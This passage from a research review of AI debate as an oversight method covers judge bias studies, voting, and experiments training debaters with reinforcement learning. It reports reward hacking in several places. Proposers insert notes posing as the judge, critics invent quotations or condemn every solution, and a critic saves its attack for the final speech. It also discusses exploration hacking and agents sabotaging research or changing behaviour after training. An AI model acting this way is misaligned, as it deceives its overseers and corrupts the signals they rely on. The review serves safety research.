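We would expect this if the judge lacks information. A judge who hasn't read the story has no reason to ask about the ship's heating, but an opponent who has read it knows which sentence is missing. Questions can make up for not having an opponent only if the judge knows where an error could be, as it does when it has a complete list of requirements.

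### What the judge already believes

A judge with full access to the evidence may still interpret it in light of its existing beliefs. A debater could exploit this by defending a false claim that fits those beliefs. Two studies measured the effect by recording judges' beliefs before the debate.

#### Controversial claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* recruited 34 judges with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones. They judged 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, for example that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o argued in both formats and could cite reference sources. The judges gave a verdict before and after three rounds in which they could ask questions. Each format had 448 sessions.

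| Judge's general view | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points in both groups, but the groups responded differently to a consultant. Mainstream judges' final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy, while sceptical judges' was only 4.7 points higher. The paper's text reports the smaller difference as not significant (p = 0.2), although one figure caption gives p < 0.01.

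Consultancy did the most damage when a consultant arguing for the wrong answer contradicted a judge who had started with the right one. Mainstream judges kept the right answer in only 39.5% of such sessions, and sceptical judges in 60.9%. In a debate, one debater always defends the right answer, which makes it harder to talk a judge out of that answer. Mainstream judges switched from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

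The study is a weaker test of debate against false beliefs than it may seem, because the judges had little bias for debate to correct. Before any argument, the sceptical judges were almost as accurate as the mainstream ones, so their general views hardly affected their verdicts on these claims.

#### People and models with a mistaken starting belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) used topics on which a mistaken general belief led to mistaken verdicts. The researchers first asked people a general question, such as whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then asked about a related detail, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or gave up research into them. Someone who thinks such aircraft never existed will tend to choose the second answer.

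The study covered ten topics, with ten details for each, and used 507 human verdicts across five experiments. Each person saw only one session. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who wrote up to 100 words in each of three rounds.

For the model judges, the researchers wrote a right or wrong general belief into the prompt. The table shows accuracy on the specific question:

| Judge | General belief | Before debate | After debate |
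|---|---|---|---|
| People | Right | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| People | Wrong | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Right | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Wrong | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | Wrong | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Wrong | 3.5% | 20.2% |

The two human groups had fewer than 50 members each, and only their combined improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.028). A group that starts at 20% also has a lot of room to improve, and even random changes of mind would raise its score.

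Random changes of mind can't explain the whole result, though. In debate, 19 of the 54 people who were wrong beforehand switched to the right answer (35%), while only 4 of the 38 who were right switched to the wrong one (11%). In consultancy, 16 of 39 switched from wrong to right (41%) and 18 of 41 from right to wrong (44%). Consultancy changed more minds, but it was no more likely to correct a mistake than to cause one. It also raised people's average confidence from 57% to 73% without making their verdicts more accurate.

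Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 moved further from the truth when they started with a wrong belief. A debate gives such a judge a well-written case for its existing belief, which it may use to dismiss the opposing case. Alternatively, the models may have been role-playing. The prompt told them to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and they may have given the first instruction more weight.

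Role-playing can't explain every decline. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after debate when the researchers gave it no belief. It may have been too weak to assess the debaters' arguments.

Model judges can be more accurate when they are assigned beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, GPT-4o judges with personas based on the human participants reached 78.5% accuracy after debates in which the debaters knew the persona, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. But GPT-4o was also the debater, so the experiment didn't test whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Designers who want to use a model as judge need to test it on questions it initially gets wrong, because average accuracy can hide errors that debate makes worse.

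### A first judgement and a second judge

One possible safeguard is to have the judge state an answer before it hears any argument. The judge could then notice when a debater had persuaded it to change that answer, and consider whether the reason was good. But stating an answer first might make the judge reluctant to give it up.

Neither study can show which effect is stronger, because every judge gave a first verdict. The researchers needed those verdicts to measure changes of mind. To test the safeguard, they would have to ask only half the judges for a first verdict and compare the two halves after the debate.

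The judge's confidence after the debate is more clearly useful. When Khan and colleagues kept only the static debate verdicts with at least 75% confidence, they retained 65% of the questions, and accuracy was 94%. For the human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the same threshold raised accuracy from 61% to 74%. A protocol could send questions below the threshold to another judge.

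#### Voting

If three judges are each right with probability *p* and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability *p*, their majority vote is right more often than a single judge when *p* is above 50% and less often when *p* is below 50%. For example, voting raises accuracy from 60% to 65% but lowers it from 40% to 35%. Voting therefore helps only if something else has already made the judges more likely to be right than wrong.

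The October 2026 study tested this by sorting people who had separately judged the same debate into 72 groups of three. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving confident judges more weight raised the figure after the debate to 65.3%. In the experiments these groups came from, individual judges were right about 59% of the time after the debate. The formula predicts 63% for a majority of three such judges, so most of the improvement came from the debate and only a few points from the voting.

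In Khan and colleagues' experiment too, pooling up to six human verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Taking the majority of repeated verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo raised its accuracy by about four points in debate but slightly lowered it in consultancy. Repeating the judgement can remove random slips but not an error that the judge makes nearly every time.

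#### Discussion among judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, some groups also discussed the question after the debate. The discussion barely changed people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after.

For model judges, the result depended on the panel's makeup. The accuracy of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when they had to reach a consensus. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%, but those judges also had different personas, so the experiment can't separate the effect of mixing models from that of mixing personas. Increasing panels from three judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy.

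The judges tended to join the majority, whether or not it was right. In panels of three copies that didn't have to agree, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. A designer who uses several judges should therefore choose ones that are likely to make different mistakes, and collect their votes before they see each other's.

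## Which steps matter when debaters are trained to win

In most debate experiments, the debaters never learn from the verdicts. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, gets a reward for each and becomes more likely to give answers like those that earned the most. If a judge's verdicts supply the reward, training also reinforces whatever leads the judge to accept a wrong answer. A model that raises its score by exploiting the judge's errors, instead of doing the task better, is reward hacking. A debate step that makes no difference with untrained debaters may prevent reward hacking when debaters are trained on the verdicts.

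Suppose a proposer is right 60% of the time and makes ordinary mistakes 39.9% of the time. In the remaining 0.1%, it gives a wrong answer with a note claiming that the judge has already approved it. The judge accepts 80% of right answers, 30% of ordinary mistakes and every answer with the note. In each round of training, the share of each kind of answer grows or shrinks in proportion to how often the judge accepts it.

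| Rounds of training | Right answers | Wrong answers with the note | Answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.1% | 60% |
| 10 | 98.5% | 1.5% | 80% |
| 20 | 87.4% | 12.6% | 83% |
| 30 | 42.6% | 57.4% | 91% |
| 40 | 7.4% | 92.6% | 99% |

With a critic that points out the note, the judge accepts such answers only 20% of the time. Before training, this critic raises the judge's accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and an ablation would almost certainly not detect so small an effect. But after 40 rounds of training with the critic, almost every answer is right.

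### A proposer that learns to fool its judge

An early study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, had copies of Llama 3 8B debate questions about stories the judge couldn't read. Training the debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while training consultants to persuade the judge did not. However, most of debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when the judge could compare two consultants who had argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches, so replying to the opponent seems to have added little. The experimenters assigned the answers, so the study couldn't show whether training makes a proposer's own answers more accurate.

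In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an experiment that could. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems with known answers. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept unchanged during training. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems, which were kept out of training. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

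The experimenters compared three sources of reward. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the judge read only the proposer's solution (A). In debate, it also read a critique (AB). In the third, a program compared the final answer with the known one. The first two versions used the known answers only to measure results.

The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. If six of them favoured the proposer, the proposer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One model learned both roles, but neither the judge nor the opponent could read a debater's private reasoning.

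| Source of reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 1 | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on known answers. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several solutions to the same problem as independent.

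The critic made a bigger difference after the peak. Without it, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's MCC declined steadily. With it, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy remained near its peak. A developer who doesn't have the correct answers can't tell when to stop training, so the version without a critic would often end up with accuracy below 72.6%.

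The proposer trained without a critic learned to insert comments that posed as the judge or a critic, similar to the note in the invented example. About 90% of its solutions contained them when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The proposer trained against a critic didn't develop these habits, although it still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

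A trick like this can spread quickly because it works on almost any question, while a mathematical technique helps with only some. Consistent with this, hacking began sooner when the experimenters trained on only a fifth of the problems.

Debate took longer to reach its peak. The experimenters had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions.

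### When the judge needed a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues also tested ABA, in which the proposer rebuts the critique and gets the same reward for the rebuttal as for its solution. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, ABA did no better than AB, because the critique alone kept the judge's verdicts stable. This matches the finding that rebuttals rarely changed a verdict at test time.

The experimenters then weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so it could no longer solve most problems itself. Each additional speech now helped. The judge's MCC held up best with ABA, then AB, then the solution alone, and the proposer's accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, the weakened judge trained a proposer almost as accurate as the one the standard judge had trained with only a critique.

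This improvement came without honest argument. The critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and the proposer replied with bold text, capital letters and accusations. The judge still focused more on the mathematics than it had with the critique alone. Kenton and colleagues don't know exactly why, but two contradictory accounts may give a judge more reason to examine the solution itself.

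The results suggest that the need for a rebuttal depends on how much stronger the debaters are than the judge. If the judge is frozen during training, this gap widens as the debaters improve. A designer who tests rebuttals only at the start of training could therefore remove them before they become useful, although nobody appears to have tested this within a single training run.

### A critic that wins too often

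Training can also teach the critic to exploit the judge. When Kenton and colleagues did preliminary runs without word limits, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. They then limited critiques, but not the proposer's solutions, to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. All three limits gave similar peak accuracy, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

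Such a limit also prevents the critic from fully explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models and protocols, debate training leads debaters to hack the judge unless the designer restricts them.

The standard prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions. The critic often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded. Its reward was one minus the proposer's, so it lost whenever it agreed and the judge then accepted the solution. A second prompt, which told the critic to present the strongest evidence against the solution, led to the same behaviour. Designers therefore can't rely on instructions to make a critic waive its objections to right answers when the reward encourages it to object.

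In preliminary runs, the experimenters also tried allowing draws, but this did no better than training without a critic. They don't describe the draw rule in detail, so the result doesn't show whether a carefully chosen reward for conceding, such as the quarter of a win in the earlier example, would work.

#### Saving the attack for the last speech

In *Research update*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) were less successful at preventing judge hacking. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on the harder problems of a standard mathematics benchmark, with the weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. Besides AB, they tested ABAB, in which the critic speaks again after the rebuttal.

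With the weak judge, debate made the proposer more accurate than consultancy did, but less accurate than training on known answers. But after the first 50 steps of training with ABAB, the judge's verdicts became much less reliable, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct answers. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. When Qwen itself was the judge, the same thing happened more slowly, and the proposer's accuracy was about the same under every source of reward.

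In ABAB, the critic also learned to agree with the proposer in its first speech and attack in its last, so the proposer had no objection to answer in its rebuttal. Guaranteeing a rebuttal is of little use if the critic can hold back its objection until afterwards. Wells and colleagues suggest having both sides write their final statements simultaneously. A designer could also end with the proposer's reply, as in ABA, or forbid new objections in the last speech. The experiment did not include any of these changes.

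#### How a harsh judge can still train a good proposer

The proposer kept improving even as the judge rejected more of its right answers. This is possible because the training method compares each solution with others for the same problem. Suppose the proposer writes eight solutions, half of them right, and the judge accepts 20% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. The average reward is 12.5%. Right solutions average 7.5 points above that and wrong ones 7.5 points below, so training still favours right answers.

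However, if the critic won every debate, every solution would earn zero and the proposer would learn nothing. A harsh judge is also unsuitable when people want to use its verdicts directly, since this one rejects 80% of correct answers.

The results from Wells and colleagues are weak evidence about how often debate training goes wrong. They report one random seed for each set-up, and they put more effort into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts. Kenton and colleagues point out that Qwen had largely mastered the problems before training, which left less to learn about mathematics. Speeches could be up to 768 tokens long, several times the longest critique allowed in the DeepMind runs. Any of these differences might explain why only one critic kept the judge reliable.

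### Whether the critic has to learn too

A frozen critic would take less compute and couldn't learn to hack the judge. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that debate with frozen critics did no better than the solution alone, and sometimes worse. They concluded that the critic must train alongside the proposer. Results from Arcadia Alignment appear to contradict that conclusion.

#### Selecting answers instead of training

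Arcadia approximated training with best-of-*n* selection, which draws *n* answers at random from a pool and keeps the one with the highest score from the judge. If the pool has *N* answers ranked from 1 (worst) to *N* (best), the probability of keeping the answer with rank *k* is

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With 50 answers, one random draw has a 2% chance of being the judge's favourite, while the best of 10 draws has an 18% chance. If that favourite is a wrong answer that fools the judge, stronger selection makes the proposer less accurate, much as training would.

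The group generated 50 solutions per question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which cost about $500 per question. With these samples, it could strengthen the proposer, the critic or the rebuttals separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the debaters, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, which answered with a single word. The 28 questions covered programming, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles (in which the solver infers a rule from coloured grids) and proofs in the formal language Lean.

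On the programming questions, selecting solutions that pleased the judge raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic, with no selection among its critiques, removed this effect. Adding an ordinary rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming questions and puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs. Debate also did better in the first two areas than giving the proposer the same number of extra thinking tokens, but it did worse on the proofs.

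Choosing the most damaging critiques or the best rebuttals made almost no further difference to accuracy on average. According to a follow-up comment on the post, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a lot. Picking the most damaging critique added little, except on the programming questions when there was also a rebuttal.

#### A convincing counterexample with the wrong number

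The effect of selecting stronger critiques varied by question. It helped on five of the ten programming questions, where the best critics found inputs on which the program failed. On another question, no critic found such an input, and selection made the result worse.

One of Arcadia's examples of success is less reassuring than it looks. It involves a walker who moves at random along the branches of a tree until they have visited every point. In a simple case, the walker starts at a centre connected to two end points. The first step reaches one end. Each attempt to reach the other takes two steps, back to the centre and out again, and succeeds half the time. The walker needs two attempts on average, so the average walk lasts 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 steps.

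The proposer's formula gives 6. A weak critique also gave 6, so it found no error in this case, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A strong critique gave 4 as the right answer, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The program was wrong, but 4 was also wrong. Selecting critiques by their effect on the judge can therefore reward those that give a definite number, whether or not it is correct.

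#### Why the two results may differ

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Best-of-*n* selection |
| Tasks | Mathematics with room to improve | Mathematics the model had largely mastered | Programming, puzzles and Lean proofs |
| Limit on critiques | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens | One to three paragraphs |
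| Last speaker | Critic in AB, proposer in ABA | Critic | Critic or proposer |
| Benefit from training or selecting the critic | Frozen critics brought no benefit | Not tested | No clear benefit on average |

Best-of-*n* selection only chooses among answers the model already gives to each question, so it can't teach the proposer a trick that works on every question, such as posing as the judge. Reinforcement learning can teach such tricks, and a proposer that keeps adapting may eventually learn what a fixed critic misses. This would explain why a fixed critic was enough for Arcadia but not for Kenton and colleagues.

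Both sets of evidence for this explanation are weak. The frozen-critic runs were preliminary, and the paper gives no figures for them. Arcadia's estimates become noisier as selection gets stronger, so the group can't rule out a small benefit from a better critic. Until someone compares frozen and learning critics over a full training run, it is safer to assume that the critic has to adapt.

### Making false objections costly

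To discourage false objections, Wells and colleagues suggest a large penalty for any that the proposer can show to be false, but they haven't tested this.

Suppose a critic wins 40% of the time when it falsely objects to a right answer, 70% when it genuinely objects to a wrong one, and 5% when it agrees. Without a penalty, the critic does best by always objecting. Suppose a checker then flags 60% of false objections and 10% of genuine ones, and each flag subtracts one win from the critic's score. A false objection is now worth 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 on average, and a genuine one 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60, so the critic does best by agreeing with right answers and objecting to wrong ones.

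The proposer can't be the only checker, because it would gain by flagging everything. A genuine objection would then be worth 0.70 − 1 = −0.30, and the critic would stop objecting. The judge or a third model has to decide whether each flag is justified, and a critic in training will look for errors in those decisions too.

Shao and colleagues used a check of this kind in DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), a system that writes and grades mathematical proofs. A grader rewarded only for giving the right mark could invent a fault in a flawed proof and still earn its full reward, so they had a second model assess whether the reported faults were real. This made the critiques more trustworthy without making the marks less accurate. However, the grader learned from human experts' marks, which would be hard to obtain for questions beyond human ability.

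An honest critic also has to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues used the known answers to train a critic in two ways, with the proposer frozen. When they rewarded it for classifying solutions itself, it learned to tell right from wrong reasonably well. When they rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or that the judge changed its verdict too rarely, and checking the critic's honesty wouldn't solve either problem.

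### What a safety case needs beyond the rules of a debate

Good rules can't ensure that training produces debaters who play well, or that they keep doing so afterwards. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what else a developer would have to show. In a safety case, a developer gives reasons and evidence for believing that a system won't cause serious harm where people plan to use it. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage the work, for instance by producing false results. The argument has four main claims:

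1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could gain much by adopting any other strategy.
2. In such an equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small while the agent is in use.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

#### Convergence and exploration

Rewards that have stopped rising aren't enough to establish the first claim, because the model may be exploration hacking, which means avoiding a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. For example, a critic might never mention a certain type of flaw, to keep people from finding out about it. Its reward would level off just as if it had learned everything useful.

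Buhl and colleagues therefore require an exploration guarantee, evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards. One of their ideas is to freeze the proposer and continue training the critic. If the proposer's reward doesn't fall much, it probably wasn't holding back. They write that they don't yet know how to obtain a robust guarantee.

Kenton and colleagues matched proposers and critics with opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. The critic seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of the run and the proposer after about 40%, and neither clearly cycled between strategies. This is encouraging, given the earlier worry that debate training might never converge, but two debaters that are stuck or holding back could produce the same pattern.

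In another test, the experimenters told the proposer to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and the proposer reached about the same accuracy as usual. In early attempts it sometimes revealed that it was trying to be wrong, once writing that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. The experimenters call this a relatively mild test. The proposer still produced enough right answers for training to reinforce them, which a model engaged in exploration hacking would avoid doing.

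Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train debaters under prover-estimator debate, the protocol that Buhl and colleagues had in mind. They worked mainly with a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on questions about long stories. They trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities and rewarded the proposer partly for exposing the estimator's errors. After up to 100 rounds, the estimator's accuracy still fluctuated around 60%, and the proposer's average reward was mostly negative. Larger models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did little better.

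Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives don't translate into something models can learn. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because the proposer hardly changed during training. In a sample debate, its subclaims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the story. These small models didn't learn to play the game, so the experiment can't show what would happen if they did.

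#### Correct answers and consistent terms

The second claim depends on both the rules and the judge. Kenton and colleagues' results support it for mathematics problems with a single final answer. The study measured only whether that answer was right, so a proposer could have reached it by faulty reasoning. These training studies did not test the claim on research plans or value judgements, where nobody can look up the answer.

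Buhl and colleagues also point out that their chosen protocol, prover-estimator debate, has no cross-examination to expose a dishonest proposer who uses a term in one sense in one subclaim and in another sense elsewhere, as with "displaces more water" in the ice cube debate. They hope future protocols will combine prover-estimator debate with cross-examination.

They worry less about the judge's random mistakes, which should average out over training, than about systematic ones. A proposer can learn to exploit a human bias or a recurring error in reasoning. The training studies used only model judges, so they provide no direct evidence of how reliable human verdicts would be as a source of reward.

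#### Continuing the debate after training

Irving and colleagues' proposal doesn't need the debate after training, but Buhl and colleagues' safety case keeps it running throughout deployment. The agent's answers and actions remain subject to debate, and the developer regularly retrains the agent on the results. Otherwise, an agent could behave well during training and then change its behaviour. The developer therefore has to guarantee the debate itself for as long as the agent is deployed.

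*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for justifying a system after it is developed, whereas established safety-critical industries use safety cases to manage hazards throughout a system's life. The criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, because it covers training and continued supervision. But none of the training studies has tested whether retraining during use keeps the error rate low.

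The fourth claim is about limiting what the remaining errors can do. The agent would work in a data centre without an outside connection, and the developer would reset it after each task. Before using the agent's final paper, the developer would put it through several debates and reject it if it failed any. Buhl and colleagues make the worst-case assumption that each remaining error is part of a deliberate plan.

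Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per task and 1% of them are bad. That is an average of ten bad actions per task, which might be harmless if effective sabotage requires 50. But an agent that takes only bad actions in one task out of 100, and none in the rest, has the same error rate. The developer therefore needs to know both how common errors are overall and how they cluster within a task.
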